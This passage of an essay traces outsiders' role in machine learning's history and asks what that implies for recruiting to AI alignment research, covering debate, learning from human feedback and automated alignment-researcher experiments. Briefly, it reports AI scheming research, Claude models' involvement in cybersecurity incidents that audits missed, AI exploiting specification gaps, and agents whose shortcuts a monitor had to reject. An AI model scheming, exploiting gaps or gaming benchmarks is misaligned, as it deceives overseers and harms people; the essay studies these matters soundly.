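If each split episode counts as half, outsiders get 5.5 episodes by either training or idea, 4.5 by standing, 4 by venue and 3.5 by post. No single test gives them more than six, even if every split goes their way. Counting an episode whenever the people behind it are outsiders on at least one test gives seven, or eight with convolutional networks. Requiring all five tests leaves only backpropagation and energy-based models.

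### People who are hard to place

Hinton counts as a psychologist by his first degree and an AI researcher by his doctorate. Between the two he worked on a study of how children aged three to five learn to talk, which collected about 170,000 utterances that nobody knew how to analyse. He went to Edinburgh in 1972 hoping to build a program called LUDWIG, the Language Understanding Device Without Innate Grammar, partly because he thought Chomsky's view that children are born knowing grammar was rubbish. The question he brought to AI therefore came from psychology, although he was an experienced neural network researcher by the time he worked on backpropagation.

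Hinton is also hard to classify, because his approach had little standing but he had AI training and excellent connections. His supervisor, Longuet-Higgins, defended orthodox AI and kept telling him to give up neural networks. Yet Longuet-Higgins had been a professor of chemistry at Cambridge and had moved into AI at about 40. Hinton told Galanos that he thinks he survived only because his father, like Longuet-Higgins, was a Fellow of the Royal Society.

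Minsky's doctorate was in mathematics, which made him an outsider by training, but by position and reputation he was one of the most powerful insiders in AI when *Perceptrons* appeared. Rosenblatt was also an outsider by training, so a definition based on training puts the two opponents in the same group.

Werbos was an outsider by all five tests, but his thesis had little effect on the field, so he counts only if credit goes to inventors rather than to the people who changed how others worked. Backpropagation would still count as an outside contribution by venue and idea if Werbos, Linnainmaa or Kelley were credited instead of Rumelhart's group, so the heated dispute over who invented it matters less to this question than it might seem.

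Whether Sutton counts as an outsider by training depends on the date used. If we use 1978, when his only degree was in psychology, reinforcement learning's origins are split between insiders and outsiders.

Michael Jordan, who helped bring probability into machine learning in the 1990s, has belonged to at least three fields. He studied psychology, took a master's degree in mathematics and wrote his doctorate in cognitive science at San Diego, where Rumelhart supervised him. He taught in MIT's department of brain and cognitive sciences before moving to Berkeley, which gave him posts in computer science and statistics. People could cite him as a psychologist or a statistician who changed machine learning, or as an insider whose teacher had helped revive neural networks. If he replaced Vapnik in the table, the verdicts on the statistical turn would stay the same, but its main figures would include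 a psychologist.

The table omits Fei-Fei Li because she built a dataset, not a method. That choice is debatable, since her contest did as much as AlexNet to change how vision researchers judged results. Adding her to the three Toronto researchers would not change the revival's classification, because they would still be the majority. If she replaced them, the revival would count as outsider work both by training (electrical engineering) and by the source of the idea (Miller's WordNet).

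Kaplan is an outsider only by training, unless his physics professorship also makes him one despite his post at OpenAI. He later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, where he is chief science officer, so readers who first hear of him now will probably take him for an insider.

In *Insiders and Outsiders* (1972), the sociologist Robert Merton examined the claim that only members of a group can properly understand it, and the opposite claim that only detached outsiders can. Everyone belongs to many groups at once, so he concluded that both doctrines are "necessarily unstable and inadequate" when they rest on just one of them. He wrote mainly about groups that most people can't leave, such as those of race and sex, and his main example was the argument for a "black social science". A physicist can join machine learning in a year or two, so the categories ought to be even less stable there. Merton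 was more interested in what insiders and outsiders gain from each other, and that question suits cases such as Rumelhart's work with Hinton better than asking who was the insider and who was the outsider.

### Where the field ends

The verdicts also depend on where one draws the boundary between machine learning and neighbouring fields. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, argued that scientists draw such boundaries themselves and redraw them when it helps them win authority, jobs or money, a practice he called boundary-work. One of his examples is John Tyndall, a physicist at the Royal Institution in London who wanted more public support for science in the 1860s and 1870s.

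Tyndall had two sets of rivals, the clergy and engineers. The clergy led national days of prayer against cattle plague and cholera, and claimed some of the credit when things improved. Against them, he presented science as practical and open to test, and he supported a proposal, never carried out, to pray for the patients of one hospital and compare its death rates before and after. Many people believed that self-taught mechanics had made the Industrial Revolution without help from science, so against engineers he presented science as the theory behind their inventions. Both descriptions were partly true, and he chose whichever one separated science from the rival he was facing.

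AI researchers helped set the boundaries of their field when they avoided the name cybernetics and left neural networks out of their first major collection. Historians still draw such boundaries. In *The Missing Interdiscipline*, a survey of more than 40 historical works on machine learning, Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog observe that people define the field's scope today by choosing which past ideas and people belong to it. They think this has kept machine learning close to AI and further from pattern recognition and operations research, though both have long studied similar problems.

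The answer changes noticeably if the field includes control theory, electrical engineering, information theory and statistics. The statistical turn then counts as the work of insiders, both by their training and by the source of their ideas, and the idea behind backpropagation also counts as coming from inside. The number of episodes with outside ideas falls from five to three, and the ideas in those three came from logic, magnetism and animal learning. The number that count as outside by training falls from five to four.

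### Who stands for the team

Most of these episodes were the work of groups, but people remember one or two names. Hinton is the most famous person connected with both backpropagation and energy-based models. If he alone counted for those two episodes, both would be insider work by training and by post, and the outsiders' total would fall from five to three by training and from three to one by post. For scaling laws, counting all ten authors instead of just Kaplan and McCandlish might change the verdict by training to split or insider.

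Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog argue that the list of names is short partly because machine learning researchers write most of the popular histories themselves, from memory, and give too much space to events they took part in. A reader who relies on these books will learn most about researchers who became famous and wrote, or who gave interviews.

### Schmidhuber's list

The choice of the ten episodes also affects the result. A conventional timeline, such as Indiana University's *History of deep learning (and some videos)*, goes from McCulloch and Pitts in 1943 to *Perceptrons* in 1969, then to Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams in 1986 and LeCun's zip codes in 1989. Schmidhuber's *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* (2022) puts Linnainmaa, Amari, Fukushima and Werbos's first paper on networks between 1969 and 1986. Schmidhuber thinks modern neural networks are closer to cybernetics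 than to what people have called AI since 1956. On his account, practical AI began no later than 1914, when the Spanish inventor Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that played chess endgames. Wiener played against it at a 1951 conference in Paris that Schmidhuber says is now often viewed as the first on AI.

Schmidhuber's history begins with Leibniz, who published the chain rule in 1676, and continues with Legendre and Gauss, who fitted straight lines to data around 1800. He calls their method of least squares the first neural network, because a network with no hidden layers and no thresholds does the same calculation. In his 2025 revision, Schmidhuber uses this to argue that engineering and mathematics produced neural networks before anyone had seen a nerve cell, and that neuroscience still contributes little. The mathematics is right, but Rosenblatt and his contemporaries seem not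 to have known of the connection, as Schmidhuber himself says, so least squares can't explain why they built networks. Calling least squares a neural network is also a kind of boundary-work, since it makes mathematicians the founders and psychologists latecomers.

A recount has to leave out Leibniz and Gauss, because they couldn't have been outsiders to a field that didn't exist yet. Twelve of Schmidhuber's sections each describe a fairly distinct advance made between 1958 and 1991.

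| Date | Advance | Who | Training | Source of the idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | Perceptron with a fixed first layer | Rosenblatt | Psychology | Psychology, and least squares according to Schmidhuber |
| 1965 | Deep networks that grow layer by layer | Ivakhnenko and Lapa | Control engineering (Ivakhnenko) | Regression |
| 1967 | Gradient training of networks with several layers | Amari | Mathematical engineering | Statistics |
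| 1970 | Backpropagation | Linnainmaa | Computer science | Numerical analysis |
| 1972 | Networks that learn patterns as stable states | Amari | Mathematical engineering | Physics of magnets |
| 1979 | Convolutional networks | Fukushima | Electrical engineering | Cat vision |
| 1990–91 | Six advances, including forerunners of adversarial networks and transformers | Schmidhuber, Hochreiter | Computer science | Mostly earlier neural network research |

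Outsiders by training made five of the twelve advances and outsiders by idea made six, which is close to the first table's five out of ten under each definition. But half the list comes from one group in Munich over about a year and a half. If those six advances counted as one episode, outsiders by training would have five of seven and outsiders by idea would have six of seven. If the field were defined as cybernetics, as Schmidhuber would prefer, Ivakhnenko, Amari and Fukushima would be insiders, and Rosenblatt would be the only outsider by training among the twelve.

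Schmidhuber admits that he may seem to have a conflict of interest, but says that he knows the history better than others and has a duty to document it. His dates are mostly sound, and he credits Soviet and Japanese researchers whom American accounts often omit. He is less convincing when he describes his own 1991 work as a kind of transformer, since the 2017 version came from work on attention in translation. The dispute hardly affects this count, though, because his group and Google's were both insiders. The same is true of the neural network revival. Cireşan's network, from Schmidhuber's group, won four image contests before Krizhevsky's AlexNet won ImageNet, but both men were computer scientists.

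Schmidhuber also points out that the list depends on when it is written. A history from the 1980s would have concentrated on theorem proving and expert systems, and one from the early 2000s on support vector machines and Bayesian methods. A historian in 1985 would have found mostly AI insiders after the field's founding, while one in 2003 would have found many people trained in statistics and electrical engineering.

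### Which conclusions hold up

The transformer and reasoning models came from insiders under every definition of an outsider and however the shifts are counted. The idea behind energy-based models came from physics, no matter which of its inventors gets the credit or how broadly the field is defined. Most researchers learned of backpropagation through *Nature* and a book by cognitive scientists, regardless of who invented it.

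Other shifts came from outsiders under only one definition of the term. The researchers who revived neural networks were outsiders only in the sense that leading researchers had rejected their approach. Those who developed scaling laws were outsiders only by training, and reinforcement learning came from outsiders only in the sense that its ideas originated outside the field. Anyone who cites all three episodes to show that outsiders transform machine learning is using a different definition for each.

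Outsiders also seem to have become less important over time. Of the 30 verdicts on the six episodes that began before 2000, 17 are "out", compared with two of the 20 on the four since 2006. The share of "out" verdicts falls on every test, though only slightly for standing. The decline by training remains if either the field's boundary is widened or Hinton is taken to represent his teams, but disappears if both changes are made.

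Some of this decline comes from how the tests work. An imported idea counts as outside only once. By the time Hinton used Boltzmann machines in 2006, they had been part of neural network research for twenty years. The degrees people earned for neural network research also changed, so a test based on degrees counts Minsky as a mathematician and Krizhevsky as a computer scientist, though both did graduate work on neural networks.

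## What does the record suggest about alignment's missing ideas?

Alignment research began outside machine learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer with no degree, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, traces the modern field to his work. David Krueger, a professor of AI in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed the field as "very fringe". AI companies and a few charities now do much of the research. An experienced machine learning researcher can therefore be as much a newcomer to alignment as a physicist or an economist. People who think the field lacks important ideas disagree about which of these newcomers it needs.

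### Whom to recruit

John Wentworth, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), compares most alignment researchers to a drunk who has lost his keys in a park but looks under a streetlight because he can see there. He explains the pattern with two invented newcomers. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when the evidence people can see is misleading. After a few months she correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere and leaves for policy work. Bob works on debate, a method in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge. He produces modest results, so he stays and his funders keep paying him. If this happens often enough, most of the field ends up on problems that give quick results, whether or not they matter.

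Wentworth thinks physicists are an exception, because those who understand the hard problems tend to see a way into them at once. He says the work takes roughly the skill of a physics postdoc, which a doctorate in almost any other technical field, including machine learning, doesn't provide. He has only a bachelor's degree himself, and says the ability matters, not the degree. He also wants these recruits to form a community mostly separate from the present one. His evidence is his own impression of people he has met, such as those at ILLIAD, a conference on alignment theory. People at such a conference have already chosen to work on hard theoretical problems, so they are weak evidence about physicists in general.

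In an October 2025 talk, written up as *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that people had put only a few thousand person-years into alignment, most of it into a handful of approaches. He argued that a new angle is therefore more likely to transform alignment than a mature field. He wants help from many disciplines because complexity theorists, learning theorists, economists, physicists and cognitive scientists might all see structure that others have missed.

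Irving's precedents come from theoretical computer science. One is public-key cryptography, which depends on operations that are easy to perform but hard to reverse. Another is the PCP theorem of 1992, which shows how to rewrite a long proof so that a checker who reads only a few random bits has a good chance of noticing any error. If one check catches a false proof half the time, ten independent checks miss it less than once in a thousand. People would need something similar to check the work of a more capable AI. Both cases show that one idea can change what is possible, but complexity theorists proved the PCP theorem themselves, so it is not evidence for outsiders. Public-key cryptography is better evidence, since Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published it in 1976 from outside the government agencies that then dominated research on codes.

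*The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (Ngo, 2026) focuses more on which concepts researchers use than on who joins the field. Richard Ngo, who used to work at OpenAI, says machine learning researchers once assumed that people set an AI's goals through its reward function, so the idea of giving it an instruction in plain language made little sense to them. They also had no place for situational awareness, a model's knowledge of its own circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Alignment researchers already had both concepts, and both turned out to apply to language models. Ngo therefore calls the long effort to translate alignment into machine learning's terms "a significant mistake", and includes his own best-known paper in that judgement.

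The people Ngo admires are mostly marginalised insiders, such as MIRI's former theorists and a group of writers who analyse language models by the personas the models adopt. He thinks they have produced most of the field's new concepts, although most of the money and jobs are elsewhere. Leo Gao, a machine learning researcher, replied that he was still not convinced the work on personas had produced anything of value. Ngo's examples are also concepts that succeeded, and he doesn't say how many of alignment's other early concepts described language models badly.

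### The UK's experiment

AISI has acted on Irving's view. In July 2025 it launched a fund called the Alignment Project, whose research agenda deliberately favoured areas that AISI staff thought the AI safety community underrated (*The Alignment Project Research Agenda*). The fund received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions (UK AISI, *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). AISI shortlisted 101 and announced 60 grants in February 2026, when the fund had grown to £27 million. For comparison, Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimates that Open Philanthropy, the largest charitable funder in the area, paid for about $12 million of technical alignment work in 2024.

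The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are using the theory of incentives and information to study how to control AI systems. One of their questions is what an AI should remember or forget, because a designer can choose this for a machine but not for an employee. At Stanford, the physicist Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, who worked on the first diffusion model, are testing a training method whose outcome follows a known probability distribution. They hope this will make it easier to predict and steer what a model learns. The portfolio also includes a grant to a charity founded by Yoshua Bengio, one of machine learning's most established insiders.

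The project's organisers know who applied and failed, so survivorship bias will distort its results less than it distorts a history of breakthroughs. But the project may be too short to produce many results. AISI had promised a second round for the summer, but by August UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* described a similar programme as unlikely in 2026. CIFAR, one of the project's funders, had supported Hinton's programme for eight years when AlexNet won the ImageNet contest.

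### The case for machine learning expertise

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later joined OpenAI's alignment team, made the opposite case in 2023. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* accepts that present methods depend on human supervision and that people will not be able to supervise systems much more capable than themselves. But Aschenbrenner was optimistic because "it's an ML problem, one we can do real science on" as models improve. On this view, researchers will increasingly be able to study the problem on real systems instead of imaginary ones, and the people best placed to do so are those who know how to train and test such systems.

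Jan Leike, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, has a plan that also depends on such people. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?*, he doesn't think researchers are ready to align systems smarter than they are. He hopes for something easier, a model that does alignment research as well as people do and that researchers trust with that work more than they trust themselves. The model can then look for the missing ideas.

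Newcomers also waste effort when they don't know the literature. Researchers in natural language processing told the publication Transformer that young people arriving in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do, tend to "reinvent" or "rediscover" existing methods. Ngo accepts a version of this point when he says that machine learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise. Newcomers can also make mistakes, such as the error in the physicists' scaling laws that DeepMind researchers corrected by training more models.

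Irving describes two possible worlds that help explain the disagreement. In Adversaria, a capable AI exploits any gap between what its designers specified and what they meant, so an alignment method has to work even in the worst case. In Basinland, training pulls a model towards good behaviour once it starts close enough, so several imperfect methods can together be enough. Cryptographers and complexity theorists would be most useful in Adversaria, while experience of training models would be more useful in Basinland. Irving says nobody knows which world we are in, and Aschenbrenner's optimism makes most sense if we are in Basinland.

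### Where today's methods came from

Alignment already has a short history of borrowing. The most widely used method, learning from human feedback, reached its modern form in 2017, when Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and say which was better. A neural network learned to predict a score $R$ for each clip, assuming that a person prefers clip $A$ to clip $B$ with probability

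$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R_A}}{e^{R_A}+e^{R_B}}$$

If $A$ scores 2 and $B$ scores 1, the probability is 73%. The robot then learned to earn high scores through reinforcement learning, and managed a backflip after about 900 comparisons. The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison, and the psychologist Louis Thurstone had proposed a similar model in 1927.

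Debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how hard it is to solve problems and check answers. Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed it at OpenAI in 2018. Complexity theorists had shown in the 1980s that a judge with limited time can settle much harder questions by watching two powerful opponents argue than by checking a single answer. In the first experiment, the judge was a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of the digits correctly when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater took turns revealing them.

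Sparse dictionary learning comes from neuroscience. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field wanted to know why the simple cells that Hubel and Wiesel had found respond to edges. They looked for a set of patterns $d_k$ that could rebuild any small patch of a photograph $x$ from only a few patterns at a time, by minimising

$$\Big\|x-\sum_k f_k\,d_k\Big\|^2 + c\sum_k |f_k|$$

where $f_k$ is the amount of pattern $k$ in the patch and $c$ sets the penalty for using many patterns. The patterns they obtained looked like the receptive fields of simple cells. In a language model, $x$ is the activity of a layer, and the patterns are often concepts a person can recognise, such as DNA sequences or legal language. Olshausen himself co-wrote a paper in 2021 that applied the method to transformers, and groups at Anthropic and elsewhere made it popular in 2023.

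Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory from about 2000 by applying algebraic geometry to statistical models, including neural networks. A standard measure of a model's complexity is roughly $\lambda \ln n$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda$ is half the number of parameters. Watanabe showed that $\lambda$ can be much smaller when many settings of the weights give the same function. The network $y = abx$ has two weights, so the standard $\lambda$ is 1. But if the right answer is always 0, any weights with $a=0$ or $b=0$ are correct, and $\lambda$ is one half. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at Melbourne, and others now estimate $\lambda$ during training, because changes in it may show when a model acquires a new ability.

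Computational mechanics, a branch of physics that James Crutchfield and Karl Young began in 1989, studies what an observer has to remember about a process to predict it. Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, and Paul Riechers, a physicist, used it with colleagues in 2024 to calculate the shape a network's internal states should form if the network perfectly tracks the hidden state of a random process. The shape was a fractal, and they found it inside a small transformer.

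| Method | Source of the idea | First published | Applied to AI systems | Who carried it across |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | Statistics and psychology | 1952 | 2017 | Mostly machine learning researchers |
| Debate | Complexity theory | 1980s | 2018 | Machine learning researchers |
| Sparse dictionary learning | Neuroscience | 1996 | 2021 to 2023 | Its inventor, then machine learning researchers |
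| Singular learning theory | Algebraic geometry | About 2000 | About 2022, for alignment | Mathematicians and physicists |
| Computational mechanics | Physics | 1989 | 2024 | A neuroscientist and a physicist |

All five ideas came from outside mainstream machine learning, which supports Irving, but the people who turned them into working methods were often machine learning researchers. Of the five, only learning from human feedback is standard in commercial systems. Sparse dictionary learning has had mixed success, and Transformer reported that Google DeepMind was pulling back from some of its work on mechanistic interpretability. None of the five required new mathematics, but in every case at least twenty years passed before someone noticed that the existing idea applied.

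### The argument from history

The historical case for recruiting outsiders to alignment has three premises.

1. Alignment today resembles machine learning in its early decades.
2. Outsiders supplied much of what machine learning needed in those decades.
3. Whatever made outsiders useful then also operates now.

The claim about early machine learning is true under some definitions. Outsiders account for two to eight of the ten main episodes, depending on the test, and for more of the early ones than the late ones. But that count doesn't show how often outsiders succeed, and most of those who did were converts, such as Tesauro and Kaplan, or worked closely with insiders, as Rumelhart did with Hinton.

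A precedent counts against Wentworth's proposal of a separate community. The physicists who followed Hopfield into neural networks mostly kept to physics departments and journals, and their results had little effect on how anyone trained networks. Kaplan and McCandlish, by contrast, influenced the size of GPT-3 within months.

Wentworth could reply that integration has drawbacks, since neural network researchers might not have lasted through their unfashionable years without workshops of their own. But their separation ended when they won contests that the rest of the field accepted. A separate community of alignment theorists would also need some way to show the rest of the field that it was right.

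### Choosing without a score

Alignment, like early machine learning, has several schools and no common list of problems. Early machine learning had no benchmarks either, but its researchers could create them because people can label a photograph or transcribe a sentence and agree on the right answer. Most of what insiders and outsiders proposed then failed on those benchmarks.

Alignment researchers have benchmarks for some faults in present models, such as flattering the user or obeying a harmful request. They have no agreed score for systems beyond human ability, because people can't reliably label the right answers. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) contrast alignment with capabilities research, where a developer can train a model, measure it and try again. In alignment, the real test would be whether a deployed system does something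 seriously harmful, and nobody can safely run it. Researchers have to use substitute tests and judge how much those show.

Those judgements can fail even for current systems. After Claude models were involved in a series of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic reported that its audits before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Insularity makes such mistakes harder to notice. Transformer describes a paper that compares research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own goals, with 1970s experiments on teaching sign language to apes, where researchers who hoped to find language tended to see it.

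Extra proposals are less valuable without good tests. Suppose researchers propose 100 methods for aligning a superhuman system and 2 of them would work. A good benchmark might pass 90% of the methods that work and 1% of those that don't. On average, 1.8 good methods and 0.98 bad ones would pass, so about 65% of the methods that passed would work. If judges had to go by how convincing an argument sounds, they might still pass 90% of the good methods but also 20% of the bad ones. Then 1.8 good methods and 19.6 bad ones would pass on average, and only about 8% of those would work. If outsiders doubled the number of proposals without changing their quality, twice as many good and bad methods would pass, and the share that work would still be about 8%.

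Supporters of outsiders have several answers. A perfect test is no help if none of the 100 methods works, so the field may still need new ideas first. Some ideas also come with their own test. Mathematicians can check a proof about debate without building a superhuman debater, though it is harder to check whether the proof's assumptions describe real systems. And outsiders may supply the missing measurements, as Kaplan's group did for scaling. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives a different reason for hope, which is that evaluation problems also slow down other valuable automation, including capabilities research, so companies will work hard to solve them. He sees limits to this, partly because mistakes in other fields may matter less.

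### Time and access

Backpropagation became widely known in 1986 but did not prevail until 2012. If the most important AI systems arrive within a few years, an idea that takes 26 years to prevail will come too late. Some AI companies think time is short. In *AI #193*, a newsletter of November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's filing for its initial public offering, in which the company warns that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. This is weak evidence about dates, because companies have legal reasons to list every risk in such filings. Two weeks later, Mowshowitz wrote that superintelligent AI researchers might or might not arrive within a year.

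Backpropagation is probably a misleading guide to how long an outside idea takes to catch on, because its adoption depended on labelled data and fast chips. Once those existed, speech researchers switched to deep networks in about three years. Kaplan's scaling laws affected OpenAI's plans almost at once. A theoretical idea about alignment might not need new hardware, but the field would still have to recognise that it was right, and the quick changes all happened where researchers already shared a score for judging results.

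Limited access to computing power and models is a newer obstacle. Hopfield simulated 100 units, and Krizhevsky trained AlexNet on two graphics cards made for games. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the publication Transformer, and the companies don't let outsiders look inside their best models. Krueger says that many researchers feel they have to work in industry to study the latest models, though some employees report having little more access than academics. The UK government offered the Alignment Project's researchers up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, which is a lot for a university but a small fraction of what a frontier training run costs.

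Much useful work needs no such access. Anyone can download models with a few billion parameters, and theorists may need no model at all. Findings from small models may not carry over to large ones, and recent experiments at Anthropic give evidence on both sides.

### Automated alignment researchers

The choice between insiders and outsiders assumes that the new ideas will come from people. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), published in April, describes nine copies of its model Claude Opus 4.6 that worked on weak-to-strong supervision, a small-scale version of the problem of supervising a more capable system. A weak model acts as teacher to a stronger one, and the score is

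$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

where the ceiling is what the student achieves when it trains on correct answers. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 80% and the student reaches 75%, the score is 0.75. Two human researchers spent seven days improving existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method did not significantly improve Claude Sonnet 4 when Anthropic tried it at production scale.

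Anthropic's researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting the data. In this experiment, agents without these starting points all quickly settled on similar ideas and made much less progress.

In the larger August study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents one fault at a time to remove from a small open model. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with the user at the expense of the truth) and power seeking. Each agent read a shared literature survey, proposed a method, trained the model for about 30 minutes and posted its result for the others. A monitor rejected methods that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test data.

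A method's score on each benchmark was the fraction it closed of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is pulled down more than an ordinary average when a method neglects one benchmark. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. The agents improved on all ten faults, and the gains held on a benchmark they had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

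Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 people who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. Each person had up to eight hours to devise a method for a fault on which they had published. On all seven faults the people covered, the agents' best method beat the best human one, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favors the agents. The people could not revise their methods after seeing a result, while the agents' figure is the best of about 150 attempts. Anthropic also sells the model that the agents ran on.

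The agents strongly favoured insiders' ideas. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods were versions of one published technique, which trains the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which developed from learning from human feedback. Removing the literature survey cut the score on sycophancy from 29.4% to 20.7%, although Chen and colleagues ran each version only once. Preference optimisation uses Bradley and Terry's 1952 formula, so the idea came from outside, but other people had already brought it into the alignment literature, where the agents found it.

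Starting from people's ideas did not help. Chen and colleagues began 30 runs with a human researcher's idea and 30 without one, and the two groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas made no difference either, which seems to contradict the April result. One possible reason is that the August agents already shared a survey covering many methods, and another is that the human ideas weren't very different from the agents' own. When Chen and colleagues had a language model rate novelty on two of the faults, the human ideas scored 36 and 41, and the agents' winning methods scored 39 and 42. All 28 people were alignment insiders, so the experiment shows little about what a physicist or an economist would have added.

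The agents can produce more unusual methods when required to. When Chen and colleagues accepted only proposals that the judge rated as sufficiently novel, the winning methods' ratings rose to 64 and 66, and the methods did at least as well on the agents' target benchmarks. In a separate audit, in which an AI plays difficult users, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Requiring novelty therefore did little harm, but it did not reliably produce methods that worked beyond those benchmarks.

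Later work also suggests that current agents are poor judges of originality. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) reports that Claude Code repeatedly treated a cosine learning-rate schedule, a standard way of lowering the learning rate during training, as a creative breakthrough. The agents had varied ideas early in a run but later fell back on adjusting settings. *AlphaIdeaBench* (2026) finds that all eight of the proposal-writing systems it tests score poorly on the novelty of the research scenarios they choose. *IdeaScientist* (2026) tries to correct this with agents that consult a store of ideas from other domains, automating the kind of borrowing that brought sparse coding from neuroscience.

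Agents could nevertheless help outsiders more than insiders. Chen and colleagues paid about $4 an hour for an agent's use of the model and $150 an hour for a human researcher. An economist with an idea for a training method no longer needs to spend two years retraining in machine learning before testing it, at least when a benchmark exists. Anthropic concluded from the April study that the bottleneck may move from proposing ideas to evaluating them. That would help an outsider with a good idea that nobody had time to try, but it would not help with ideas about superhuman systems, which have no benchmark and so lie outside what Wentworth calls the streetlight.

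Bowkis and colleagues give a reason to keep people from other fields involved even if agents become better researchers. Copies of one model share their weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. Suppose three studies indicate that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. All three would mislead one time in a thousand if their errors were independent, but may mislead one time in ten if they share a flawed assumption. Human researchers who trained together and read the same papers also share assumptions, so a physicist or an economist may be worth including as a critic even if they never propose a method that works.

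Chen and colleagues have published their code, so it would be fairly easy to test whether more distant ideas help the agents. Someone could repeat the 30 runs with starting points from mathematicians, economists and physicists who have never read the alignment literature, and compare the results with those of the same agents working alone.
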